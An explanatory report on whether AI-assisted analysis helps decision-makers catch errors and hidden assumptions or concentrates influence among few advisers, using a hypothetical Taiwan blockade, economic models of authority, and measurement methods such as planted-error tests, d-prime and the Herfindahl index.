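# How AI-assisted analysis changes error detection and adviser concentration in government and corporate decisions

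## Why might AI expose mistakes, and why might it give a few advisers more influence?

Strategic analysis is work that informs a consequential choice under uncertainty, such as an intelligence assessment, a military plan or a study of whether a company should enter a new market. Governments and companies now give parts of this work to large language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply to instructions. The models summarise evidence, suggest explanations, criticise drafts and recommend courses of action. For example, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), the deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that AI tools would help analysts draft key judgments and compare drafts with the agency's professional standards. He also said the CIA had first used AI to generate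 an intelligence report in 2025.

AI-assisted analysis could change both error detection and adviser concentration. Error detection means finding the false facts, faulty inferences and unsupported assumptions in an analysis before the decision is made. Adviser concentration is the degree to which the advice that shapes a decision comes from few people, agencies or models. AI could improve or worsen either one. A model can compare a plan with thousands of documents overnight and find a fact that the staff missed. It can also make a weak plan look so polished that people are discouraged from checking it. In *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?*, the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo (2026) warns that AI may hand leaders back their own assumptions "with the authority of objective analysis". Her warning is a prediction, as are most of the hopeful claims so far.

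### How a judgement reaches the person who decides

The U.S. Intelligence Community's *How the IC Works* describes the official process for the country's 18 intelligence organisations. Policymakers set priorities, agencies collect information, specialists process it into usable form, and analysts turn it into assessments. Briefers then deliver these, for instance in the President's Daily Brief. The work is evaluated for bias and accuracy throughout. The president makes the decision outside this cycle, with advice from the National Security Council (the vice president, several cabinet secretaries and the national security adviser). Companies follow a similar process. A strategy team or consulting firm gathers market data and writes a study, a senior partner reviews it, and the board sees a slide deck and votes.

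Suppose that China blockades Taiwan, which depends on imported liquefied natural gas, and that American planners propose to put gas tankers under the US flag and escort them with warships. The think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025) cites a precedent from the late 1980s, when the United States reflagged Kuwaiti tankers to protect them from Iranian attack. Collectors supply satellite images of the Chinese fleet and figures for Taiwan's gas stocks. Analysts estimate how long the stocks will last, naval planners work out how many escorts a convoy needs, and reviewers check the draft. By the time it reaches the president, it may be a single line saying that escorts will probably restore gas deliveries within a month.

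Each stage shortens the one before, so the president sees almost none of the evidence and has to trust that somebody earlier in the chain looked for the weak points. The escort plan has a serious one, the hidden assumption that there will be tankers to escort. A hidden assumption is a premise that a conclusion depends on but that the analysis does not state or test. FDD warns that gas supplies could "evaporate" if a committee of the London insurance market lists the waters around Taiwan as high-risk. The plan could therefore fail over insurance even if the naval staff got every warship calculation right. *Lights Out?*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) based on 26 wargames, raises a similar concern. According to Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan’s electricity, war game warns* (2025), CSIS concluded that the most important preparation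 would be the ability to assemble large numbers of merchant ships and crews, with government insurance replacing commercial insurers, who avoid war zones.

The plan may also depend on the unstated assumption that Chinese ships will let the convoy pass. Defense News describes five war games in which most players seemed reluctant to escalate, yet naval forces exchanged fire and took losses every time.

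American intelligence agencies already have a rule against this sort of omission. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, defines assumptions as suppositions that frame or support an argument. Analysts should state them when an argument depends on them or when they bridge an important gap in the information, and should explain what follows if they prove wrong. The directive also defines "probably" as a 55 to 80 per cent chance. Under these rules, the line about escorts would need an addition such as "This judgement assumes that shipowners can get insurance. If they cannot, deliveries will not resume, and a high-risk listing in London would be the first sign." But analysts can state only the assumptions they have noticed. Noticing them is the hard part, so agencies teach structured analytic techniques, which are written procedures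 that make analysts set out their assumptions, evidence or alternative explanations.

### Where AI enters

Models come into this chain at several points, and the risks differ from one to the next.

Summarising comes earliest, between collection and analysis, and happens again before the briefing. A model can read material that no naval analyst would open, including circulars from marine insurers, and so reveal the missing premise. It can also omit the circular from its summary, and someone who reads only the summary cannot tell that anything is missing. Whoever chose the documents and wrote the instructions has narrowed the evidence for everyone at later stages.

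Analysts can also ask a model for hypotheses. ODNI requires them to assess plausible alternatives, especially when uncertainty is high, and a model can list some in seconds. For a Chinese blockade, it might suggest a prelude to invasion, a way to force talks, or an exercise that Beijing plans to call off. A tired team may well get a broader list this way than it would have written itself, but it becomes a problem if every team in every agency starts from the same list.

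Criticism comes later, at review. A reviewer gives the model the draft and asks what would have to be true for the escorts to succeed. This is close to the use that Ellis described, of comparing drafts with professional standards, and it is the most direct route to more error detection. Its weakness is that reviewers may take a short list of flagged problems for a complete one. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, even against other evidence. People also err in the other direction. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) 

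compares automation bias with algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice even when the advice is good, at the US Military Academy and among the general public. In the blockade case, automation bias would let the model's own mistakes through, and aversion would throw away its correct warning about insurance.

Finally, AI can enter a decision through the recommendation. A decision-support system is software that organises information or recommends actions while a person keeps the formal right to decide. It might rank the escort plan above an airlift or negotiations. The president can ignore the ranking, but might not with only forty minutes to spare. Economists have a way of analysing that choice.

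### The right to decide and control over the decision

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Their model has a principal, who holds the formal right, and an agent, who proposes projects. Each makes an effort to find out what the possible projects are worth. The principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e. An informed principal picks her favourite project, worth B to her. If only the agent has the information, he recommends his own favourite, which is worth a fraction α of B to her on average; α measures how far their interests agree. Her expected payoff is

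E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E),

where g(E) is the cost of her effort to inform herself. The middle term covers the cases in which she approves the agent's proposal without knowing enough to judge it. She is not being careless. As long as α is above zero, approval serves her better than a blind choice of something else. In those cases the agent has real authority, although the formal right has not moved.

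In a hypothetical case, the president's staff studies six proposals in ten and the defence department is well informed about eight in ten. The department's view is then accepted on trust in 0.4 × 0.8, or 32 per cent, of cases. If a crisis leaves time to study only two in ten, the share doubles to 64 per cent. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that raise a subordinate's real authority, and a blockade brings both. They give examples from government and from business, where boards defer to executives, who often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects.

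The theory is about people, but it suggests that AI's effect depends on whose information it improves. A model that helps the president's staff question the defence department's plan raises E and takes real authority away from the department, though the staff may come to rely on the model instead of the department. A model inside the department raises e and gives the department more real authority. If AI mainly gives the president more to read, E falls and the department again gains authority. The formula implies that the president can be better off even when a better-informed department gets its way more often, because the proposals she approves on trust rest on better information. Closer supervision also has a drawback, since an agency that expects its superiors to overrule it has less reason to investigate.

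### The Carnegie workshop

*How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes a workshop at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace that applied similar questions to a Taiwan crisis. Chivvis and Kavanagh designed a hypothetical Chinese blockade and asked experts on technology and on the region to discuss it. The group was given an imaginary AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain the likely consequences. The experts wanted to know how the system worked and why it recommended what it did, and to weigh its answers against those of the people in the room, rather than simply take its advice. The assistant gave them another source of advice, but they needed time to assess it.

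Chivvis and Kavanagh concluded that an AI assistant could either improve or harm the quality of a group's discussion. It could challenge the preferred strategy, add options and check that the group had considered the main alternatives. That would counter groupthink, in which the desire for consensus suppresses criticism and a group agrees too early. The psychologist Irving Janis made the idea famous in 1972 with a study of foreign-policy fiascoes. But the group could also end up simply agreeing with the assistant. One participant compared its presence to having Henry Kissinger at the table. If officials think the system knows more than they do, and time is short, even an experienced specialist may keep quiet. The effect depends mainly on how much confidence the group places in the system, so Chivvis and Kavanagh emphasize training and prior experience with it.

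They also argue that AI would shift influence between agencies. Systems reflect their developers' assumptions, so an assistant built by the Defense Department might recommend different actions than one built elsewhere. The agencies with the most money are likely to build the most capable systems, and if the Defense Department has the best one, its views will carry more weight in a crisis. This is plausible, but it assumes that agencies build their own systems. If they buy commercial models, some of the influence may go to the supplier, or to the office that writes the instructions and provides the data. Ellis evidently had the supplier in mind when he said, in the speech Defense One covered, that the CIA could not let "the whims of a single company" constrain its use of AI.

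The workshop is weak evidence. Chivvis and Kavanagh do not give the number of participants, and no second group worked through the same crisis without an assistant. The assistant was imaginary, so it gave no real advice in which the experts could catch or miss a mistake. The discussion shows that informed people find both outcomes believable, but it does not show how often either would occur. In a December 2023 wargame at George Mason University, described in the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024), a human council and an AI council each responded to Chinese pressure on Taiwan. That wargame compared human decisions with AI decisions, but measuring the effect of AI assistance would require comparing people who have it with similar people who do not.

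### Why the two effects can come apart

Error detection and adviser concentration are separate questions, although having more advisers often means more chances to catch a mistake. Detection depends on whether somebody with the relevant knowledge checks the relevant claim, while concentration depends on whose advice shapes the choice. One good critic can find an error that a dozen advisers missed because they all skipped the same page.

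Accounts of the White House's planning for its campaign against Iran illustrate the difficulty, though they concern human advisers rather than software. Ynet's *How Trump’s gutted White House war room shaped the Iran showdown* (2026), which relays a CNN investigation, reports that President Trump had cut the National Security Council's staff from about 200 to less than half that and relied on a narrow circle. Former officials blamed this approach for an underestimate of the threat to the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran did close, although two of them granted that a small council can act faster. The Jerusalem Post's *Gabbard warned Donald Trump an Iran attack could close Hormuz*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the president had received a warning that the strait could be closed. If both accounts are right, someone spotted the danger despite the narrow circle, and the failure lay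 in what the decision-makers did with the warning.

With AI in the process there are four possible combinations. The table compares each with the same blockade decision made without AI.

| | More people, agencies or models shape the advice | Fewer people, agencies or models shape the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **People find more errors** | The transport and treasury departments go through the escort plan with separate models. One model points to the insurance problem, and a shipping specialist who had never attended before explains it to the council. | The defence department's model flags the insurance problem in the first draft. The White House is impressed, sends later plans to that department alone and stops consulting the others. |
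| **People find fewer errors** | Six departments use AI to write long, fluent papers, each with its own argument. The president's staff has one evening to read them and checks none, so the insurance problem survives. | One department's model summarises the evidence and recommends escorts. Officials trust it and cancel the outside review, and nobody asks who will insure the tankers. |

AI could also help a company catch a mistake while narrowing its sources of advice, or bring in more advice without exposing the mistake. A chief executive considering a foreign market might use a model to compare a consultant's study with customs records, find a sales figure that the consultant had counted twice, and conclude that there is no longer any need to wait for the regional managers' comments. Another firm might give every regional manager a model, receive twenty confident memos instead of the usual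 three, and miss the double counting.

The two effects can still influence each other over time. When the White House in the table stops consulting the treasury, it loses the officials most likely to notice the next insurance problem, including one that the defence department's model does not flag.

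## How can error detection and adviser concentration be measured?

Measuring whether AI helps reviewers catch mistakes requires knowing how many mistakes a document contains, which nobody knows for a real plan. Researchers therefore plant errors in a document and count how many the reviewers find. Medical journals used this method long before language models. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ three test papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. On the first paper, the reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or 29 per cent. Short training courses made little difference, and the average was still only 3.0 on the third paper, so expert reviewers without AI provide a low baseline for comparison.

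### Detection, false alarms and discrimination

The detection rate is the share of real errors that reviewers flag, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound statements that they flag wrongly. The detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, because a reviewer who flags every statement detects 100 per cent of the errors.

In a hypothetical test, an intelligence unit plants errors in 20 of the 100 statements in an assessment, leaving 80 sound. Two comparable groups of reviewers read the assessment, one with an AI assistant and one without.

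| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found, out of 20 | 9 | 13 |
| Sound statements wrongly flagged, out of 80 | 4 | 16 |
| Detection rate | 45% | 65% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 20% |
| Share of all flags that are correct | 69% | 45% |
| Discrimination (d-prime) | 1.5 | 1.2 |

The AI group finds four more errors, yet it has become worse at telling errors from sound statements. The last row measures that ability. It comes from signal detection theory, which Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, apply to people who check AI-assisted work. The theory supposes that each statement arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Errors arouse more on average than sound statements do, but the two bell curves overlap, and the reviewer flags whatever exceeds a personal threshold. D-prime is the distance between the peaks of the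 two curves in standard deviations:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Without AI this gives −0.13 − (−1.64), or about 1.5. With AI it gives 0.39 − (−0.84), or about 1.2. A reviewer who flagged statements at random would score zero.

The threshold is minus one half of the sum of the same two z values. It is 0.89 for the unaided group and 0.23 for the AI group, so the AI group flags statements much more readily. If the unaided group had been told to be more suspicious, and had also flagged 20 per cent of the sound statements, its d-prime of 1.5 implies that it would have found about 15 of the 20 errors, two more than the AI group.

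The AI group's result may still be preferable to the cautious one. It has four more detections and twelve more false alarms, which is worthwhile if a missed error does more than three times as much harm as a false alarm. In the blockade example, an overlooked insurance problem could make the whole escort operation fail, while a false alarm takes up perhaps an hour of an analyst's time. False alarms matter more if the reviewers have only one evening to work through 29 flags. Peh and colleagues also note that a test which scores only detections rewards suspicion. They put true but surprising statements next to the planted errors, and a candidate must leave the true statements unflagged to pass.

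A single test of this size is weaker evidence than it appears from the table. If each group's figures come from one reading of one document, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly minus 10 to plus 50 percentage points for the gain in detection, and from about 5 to 25 points for the rise in false alarms. The unit could conclude little more than that AI made its reviewers flag more sound statements. Peh and colleagues advise estimating d-prime over several tests. They also add 0.5 to each count, because z is infinite for a reviewer who finds every error or none.

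### Building a fair test

Many recent tests do not count false alarms. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI systems, without human reviewers, on ten psychology papers containing 100 planted errors. The best system, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. But the best system made 512 comments, and Litvak did not check whether those that didn't identify planted errors were right. Some probably were, since the original papers had flaws of their own.

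The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions, such as the removal of a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. This matters for strategic analysis because hidden assumptions are also left unstated. A test that only alters figures and dates will overstate a tool's ability to find them.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) has a better design. Its AI reviewers receive four versions of each paper, one clean and three with errors. Each faulty version contains one error of each of four types, at severities from subtle to blatant. Comments on the clean version help to estimate false alarms. Having only four errors per version is also closer to real work than the invented test's 20 errors in 100 statements, which would soon teach reviewers to expect errors in every paragraph.

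A reviewer can also flag a faulty sentence for the wrong reason. For example, an official might reject the forecast of gas deliveries because the tankers seem too slow, and miss the insurance problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests language models as overseers of recommendations, separately counts "right-reason hits", in which the overseer names the criterion that the recommendation violated.

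Measuring error detection also requires knowing whether the person or the model found the errors. In trials by Peh and colleagues, a current commercial model given both a faulty draft and its source documents corrected every error in all 15 runs, across two tasks. Someone who pasted in the material and submitted the model's reply would have seemed to be an excellent reviewer. A study of AI assistance therefore needs separate results for people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. If the model alone would have found 16 of the 20 errors and the people using it reported 13, they either discarded correct warnings or never asked for them.

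Comparing studies also requires checking their definitions. When a person at first disagrees with the AI, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) defines accepting its correct advice as a "hit" and accepting its wrong advice as a "false alarm." These rates describe how people respond to advice, so they cannot be compared with a detection rate for errors in a document.

Planted errors also tend to be easier to detect than natural ones. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tests models that check clinical notes. The same model scored 0.939 on errors constructed by researchers and 0.827 on errors curated by physicians. On real notes from software vendors, detection and false alarms both rose steeply. Changing how strictly an error was defined moved the share of notes with something to report from 27.8 to 96.5 per cent. Intelligence analysts would probably disagree at least as much about which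 unstated assumptions count as mistakes.

One way to measure both missed errors and false alarms is to plant errors and also have people check a tool's flags in real documents. *To Err Is Human* (2025) did this for published AI research. It planted 90 errors in 15 papers to estimate how many its checking tool would detect. It also manually checked every flag in a sample of 60 other papers, all of which the tool had marked as containing a possible substantive mistake, to see how many flags were correct. An agency could do the same with old assessments, although this would still not count natural errors that nobody flagged.

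### Counting advisers

Economists use the Herfindahl index to measure how far a few firms dominate a market, and it works equally well for adviser concentration. The index is the sum of the squares of each adviser's share of the influence over a decision. It is 1 if one adviser has all the influence and approaches zero if very many advisers have a little each. Its inverse, the effective number of advisers, is easier to picture because it is the number of equally influential advisers who would produce the same index.

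| Situation | Calculation | Herfindahl index | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five advisers with equal influence | 5 × 0.2² | 0.20 | 5 |
| One adviser with 60%, four with 10% each | 0.6² + 4 × 0.1² | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| Five equal advisers who each take half their content from one model, counted by source | 0.5² + 5 × 0.1² | 0.30 | 3.3 |

In the last case, five department heads still attend the meeting, so a count of people gives 5. A count of sources gives only 3.3, because the model supplies half of everything the president hears. The count of people shows how many could object in the meeting, while the count of sources shows how widely one source's mistakes can spread.

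A shared model does not always lower the effective number of sources. If the five advisers each take only a fifth of their content from it, the number rises to about 6, because the model adds a source without dominating the others. The number falls below 5 once the model's share exceeds one third, and at four fifths it is only 1.5. A survey that records only whether officials use AI would therefore not show whether the model is one more adviser or the dominant one.

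The choice of what to count also matters in practice. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, applied the index to the model families named in medical research. They squared percentages instead of fractions, so the maximum is 10,000. The index fell from 5,424 in early 2023 to 1,281 in the second quarter of 2026, equivalent to a rise from 1.8 to 7.8 effective families, although papers in that last quarter named 37. Mentions in papers do not measure influence over treatment. The count also treats GPT-4 and OpenAI's o-series as separate families, and combining each company's models would raise the index. Counting suppliers suits an agency worried about a supplier changing its terms, while counting models suits one worried about shared blind spots. Even then, different models may make correlated errors, which the index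 does not capture.

### Where the shares come from

The hard part of measuring adviser concentration is finding each adviser's share of influence, because real authority often consists of a decision-maker's unspoken trust in someone else's information. Once the shares are known, the calculation is easy.

One way to measure adviser concentration is to count each adviser's statements in meeting records. *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (2023) uses records of 791 National Security Council meetings and 1,894 informal presidential meetings, from the Truman to the Reagan administrations. It splits them into more than 104,000 "speech acts", each an uninterrupted statement by one person. On one page it reproduces, from a meeting on Vietnam in September 1969, six advisers make twelve statements. The diplomat Philip Habib and General Creighton Abrams make three each, Henry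 Kissinger and Secretary of State William Rogers two each, and two others one each. Treating each adviser's share of the statements as a share of influence gives a Herfindahl index of 0.19 and an effective number of 5.1 advisers.

A discussion can look broad in a transcript even when some advisers have much more influence than others. Few historians would say that Kissinger and Rogers had equal influence over Nixon, for example. Jost (2025), in *The Role of Advisors*, distinguishes three ways advisers shape crises: giving counsel, controlling the agenda and applying political pressure. A transcript mainly captures counsel. It also wouldn't show that an AI model had written half of an adviser's briefing notes.

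*Advisers and Aggregation* also measures influence from the decisions made. The researchers coded 950 decisions as cooperative or conflictual and estimated each participant's hawkishness from biographical details, using a 1976 survey of foreign-policy leaders to calibrate the estimates. They could then compare the decisions with the participants' hawkishness. This method does not depend on who talked most, but it needs hundreds of decisions and cannot show who influenced any particular one. No government has published a comparable archive of decisions made with AI.

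Researchers can measure influence closer to when it occurs by comparing drafts. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a blockade at 40 per cent, reads a model's estimate of 80, and then writes 60. The analyst has moved halfway to the model's estimate, so the advice has a weight of 0.5. For prose, a researcher can record which recommendations appear only after a particular department or model has commented, and which of those remain in the final version. The order of comments has to vary, or the last commenter will seem more influential than the others. Private conversations can also change a draft without leaving a comment.

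Citations are easy to collect but can misrepresent who or what influenced a decision. Analysts may cite a respected report to support a conclusion they had already reached, and may not mention the chatbot that suggested that conclusion. Researchers can also survey decision-makers about whose advice changed their minds, but decision-makers can name only the influences they know about and may prefer to credit themselves.

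Network centrality measures a person's position in the flow of advice. Researchers draw a line between any two people who consult each other, then calculate each person's betweenness, which is the share of shortest routes between the others that run through that person. If five regional managers speak only to a chief of staff, who alone briefs the chief executive, every route between the other six people runs through the chief of staff, whose betweenness is 1. If the managers also gain direct access to the chief executive, that figure drops to one third.

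AI makes it harder to map who advises whom. Managers who used to telephone one another may start asking the same model instead. If researchers leave the model out of the network, the managers appear isolated, but if researchers include it, the model may be the most central node. Centrality measures the opportunity to influence people, who may still ignore the advice they receive.

### What different kinds of study can show

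None of these measures says by itself whether AI caused a change. That depends on the design of the study.

| Design | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised laboratory experiment | Whether access to AI changes detection and false alarms when the errors are known | Students or online recruits do short tasks in place of officials |
| Field experiment | Whether AI changes error detection or the sources of advice in a working organisation | People without the tool borrow it, or its output, from colleagues |
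| Wargame | How a group under pressure handles AI advice and who stops speaking | Few games, no agreed right answer, and often secret results |
| Usage logs | Who consults which model, when and about what | No evidence that the advice was right or affected the decision |
| Interviews | Why people trusted or rejected advice, including in private conversations | Faulty memory, and refusals from people who know the most |
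| Review after a failure | How a particular error passed every check | No comparison with decisions that turned out well |

Laboratory experiments give the clearest evidence on error detection, but they usually don't test the professionals who do the work. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running studies of AI's effect on human performance. Most of the studies they discussed recruited whoever was easiest to reach, and the median number of participants was 110. One expert had recruited law students because practising lawyers cost too much. *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026) reports that AI support made novice reviewers less accurate at spotting flaws in software requirements. Experienced engineers might have rejected the bad suggestions, but they might also have rejected good ones.

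Field experiments have more suitable participants but less control over them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an employee who passes AI-generated templates to colleagues in the comparison group. Their work improves too, so the measured effect of AI shrinks. Those colleagues may also use a chatbot themselves. One expert in Paskov and colleagues' study observed that patients in a drug trial could not obtain the drug so easily.

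Researchers can limit the problem by giving AI to whole teams, but this greatly reduces statistical power. Suppose 200 analysts work in ten teams of twenty, and teammates' results have a correlation of 0.1. The standard correction divides 200 by 1 + 19 × 0.1, so the analysts count as about 69 independent people. The loss is greater for adviser concentration because the index is calculated for each decision rather than each analyst. If each team makes one decision, the experiment has ten observations. Another expert suggested using the gradual introduction of new tools. Companies often cannot supply everybody at once, and if they choose the order at random, they get an experiment for little extra money.

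Secrecy biases the evidence in a way that larger samples cannot fix. The experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies and did not expect to publish three of them, for proprietary or security reasons. The interview study has a similar gap, since 53 people were invited, 16 accepted, and only one of those worked for an AI company. Wargame results and government usage logs are likely to be kept secret even more often. If agencies release the exercises that went well and classify the rest, the published success rate will be higher than the real one.

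Even complete access would leave many outcomes unknown. If the president rejects the escort plan, nobody learns whether insurers would have covered the tankers. If the president approves it and it fails, an investigation may trace the mistake to a model's summary, but that one case cannot show that AI makes such failures more common. Finding that AI helped prepare eight out of ten failed plans would not show this either if staff used AI for eight out of ten plans in general. Investigators would also never see the plans that contained the same mistake but succeeded by luck.

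Language models are also replaced faster than studies of them are published. In *When Technology Outruns Science*, Gabashvili (2026) examined 1,845 publications that evaluated language models. Among those from 2026 whose newest tested model had an identifiable successor, 97 per cent appeared after the successor's release. Slow journals explain only part of this. Of the journal articles that appeared after the successor's release and had usable submission dates, about four fifths reached the journal when the successor was already out. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that the median randomised trial in medicine tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for preprints. But 62 per cent of the trials had used a discontinued model family, and the few trials of current families were no further behind than other studies. Researchers could therefore avoid some of the delay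 by choosing newer models at the start.

Readers often cannot tell how old the evidence is. Gringras (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, found that only 18.4 per cent of the papers available in full text stated when the evaluation took place. Suppliers may also change a model during an experiment without telling anyone, so early and late participants use different tools under the same name.

*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) argues that a 500-day-old study may remain authoritative about the setting it measured, as long as nobody presents it as a test of current systems. A particular model's detection rate probably becomes outdated fastest. People's readiness to accept a confident answer may change more slowly, although practice with AI can change that too. An agency can rerun the model-only part of a planted-error test whenever its supplier releases an update. To repeat the human part,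 it needs new reviewers or a new document, because the original reviewers may remember where the errors are.

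## Can AI bring hidden assumptions into the open?

Every AI system in Litvak's test overlooked the same deletions, probably because a missing premise leaves nothing on the page to check. Structured analytic techniques make people look for missing premises deliberately. A language model can now carry out the written steps in minutes, but it is less clear that the steps work, for people or for models.

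In an invented example, a country imports most of its rare-earth permanent magnets, which go into electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. Its economics ministry drafts this judgement: "The country can probably close its magnet supply gap within five years. It uses 10,000 tonnes a year and makes 2,000. Companies have announced plants that will add 9,000." The conclusion looks safe because production would reach 11,000 tonnes a year, more than the country uses.

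### Four techniques, applied to the magnet judgement

In a key assumptions check, analysts write the judgement in one sentence and list every premise it needs, including those the draft leaves out. For each premise, they ask why it should hold, what could make it fail, and what they would expect to see if it failed. A model can do all of this when given the draft and an instruction such as "List what else would have to be true."

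| Premise | In the draft? | Observation that would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| The country makes 2,000 tonnes a year | Stated | Factory records show lower output |
| Companies have announced 9,000 tonnes of new capacity | Stated | Two of the announcements turn out to describe the same plant |
| The plants will reach full output within five years | Unstated | Builders have still not ordered furnaces at the end of year two |
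| Demand will stay near 10,000 tonnes | Unstated | Orders from carmakers and other buyers grow by 5 per cent a year |
| The plants can get refined rare earths without the dominant foreign supplier | Unstated | In year three, no other refiner has agreed to supply them |
| Buyers will approve the new magnets | Unstated | Carmakers reject the samples |
| The plants can sell at a profit | Unstated | Foreign producers cut prices and a builder suspends work |
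| The new magnets are of the types the country lacks | Unstated | No plant intends to make the heat-resistant magnets that motors need |

The last column gives the ministry something to watch. A model can also pad the list with false alarms, which are premises that every plan relies on, such as the absence of a civil war.

The CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed the analysis of competing hypotheses, which starts from several possible outcomes instead of one judgement. Analysts list the evidence, mark whether each item is consistent (C) or inconsistent (I) with each hypothesis, and discard items that fit every hypothesis equally well. They provisionally favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, check whether that result depends on one or two doubtful items, and record what future events would change it. If the ministry also had reports about supply contracts and early deliveries,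 a model could fill in the matrix as follows:

| Evidence | New supply closes the gap | Plants open but still depend on foreign material | Most plants never reach full output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies have announced 9,000 tonnes of capacity | C | C | C |
| One foreign country refines most rare earths | C | C | C |
| No plant has a contract with another refiner | I | C | C |
| Several plants are ahead of schedule and already delivering to carmakers | C | C | I |
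| Items against the hypothesis | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The missing contracts distinguish between the three outcomes and point to the premise about refined material. The announcements, which were the draft's main argument, don't help distinguish between them.

The marks are crude, however. Suppose a report is 90 per cent likely under one hypothesis and 30 per cent likely under another. Analysts might mark it as consistent with both, although by Bayes' rule it triples the odds of the first against the second. Counting inconsistencies also gives a rumour the same weight as a signed contract.

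In a premortem, a method that the psychologist Gary Klein popularised, the team leader announces that five years have passed, the plan has failed and the country still lacks magnets. Everyone privately writes down reasons for the failure, the group collects them one by one, and the planners revise the plan. A model given the same announcement might suggest that carmakers spent three years testing samples, or that the plants stood idle for want of dysprosium, an element that helps magnets withstand heat. But it can't supply what only a person in the room knows, such as that the furnace supplier has stopped answering calls. Private writing is meant to bring out that kind of knowledge.

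A red team attacks the plan from an opponent's position. Its members decide who the opponent is and what it wants and knows, choose its best move, let the planners respond, and record which of the plan's assumptions the move showed to be wrong. A model playing the dominant foreign supplier might cut magnet prices for two years, until the new plants run out of money. A team that prepared only for the more obvious threat, a ban on exports of refined material, could miss the price cut.

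### Do the techniques help people?

Researchers tested these techniques on people before analysts had language models, and found weaker results than the techniques' popularity suggests. The analysis of competing hypotheses has the most discouraging record. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned fifty intelligence analysts to use the technique or not on a problem with known correct probabilities. Analysts trained in the technique did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, was mixed, and the technique may have made judgements less consistent and less accurate.

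*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) likewise found that analysts who used the technique were slightly less accurate than colleagues who used no particular method, although they were better at telling which information was useful. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent and then combining them across analysts cut the average error by 61 per cent. The two papers share authors and a similar design, so they are weaker evidence than two independent trials would be. But Whitesmith (2019) tested the version that the British government taught and also found no reduction in confirmation bias.

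One result is partly favourable. Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, found that the technique reduced the bias, but only among participants without professional experience of intelligence work. Experienced analysts may already follow the matrix's steps informally, or they may fill it in to suit a conclusion they have already reached. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

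The evidence for premortems is more encouraging but concerns a different outcome. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 people to assess a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic, and a premortem lowered their confidence in it more than listing its weaknesses did. Lower confidence is an improvement only if the plan is bad, and the study did not measure whether people found real flaws. *Back to the future* (Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, 1989) is often cited as evidence that imagining an event has already happened helps people identify its causes, but the study measured the explanations people gave, not whether those explanations were right.

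The closest evidence on red teams comes from experiments on organised disagreement. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) gave groups of business students a strategy case. Groups that had to attack a proposal, or build a rival one on opposing assumptions, produced better assumptions and recommendations than groups that sought consensus. Building a rival proposal brought out assumptions more effectively than attacking one. Students in the consensus groups were happier with the process, which may help explain why companies use consensus.

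There is less evidence on the key assumptions check by itself. In a RAND pilot study, Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016) found that intelligence publications using structured techniques generally covered a broader range of outcomes than others did. But analysts had chosen when to use the techniques, and may have used them on subjects where many outcomes already seemed possible. A ministry that gives these procedures to a model is therefore automating methods for which there is, at best, modest evidence that they work when people use them.

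### Do they help models?

*Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of models, using 988 cases built from finished documents, including scientific papers, company filings, accounts of computer failures and American accident investigations. A model removed the conclusions and causal claims, leaving the facts that someone might have had beforehand. Fifteen models then proposed hypotheses with supporting evidence. Another model judged the hypotheses by comparing two sets at a time, then repeating each comparison with the order reversed.

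Every model did the task twice, once directly and once with a library of twelve techniques it could choose from. The library included competing hypotheses, an assumptions check, a premortem and devil's advocacy. On average, the techniques made almost no difference. Nine models improved and six got worse. Kimi K2.5, the weakest model, improved the most, from winning 12 per cent of its comparisons to winning 21 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest, fell from 72 to 57 per cent.

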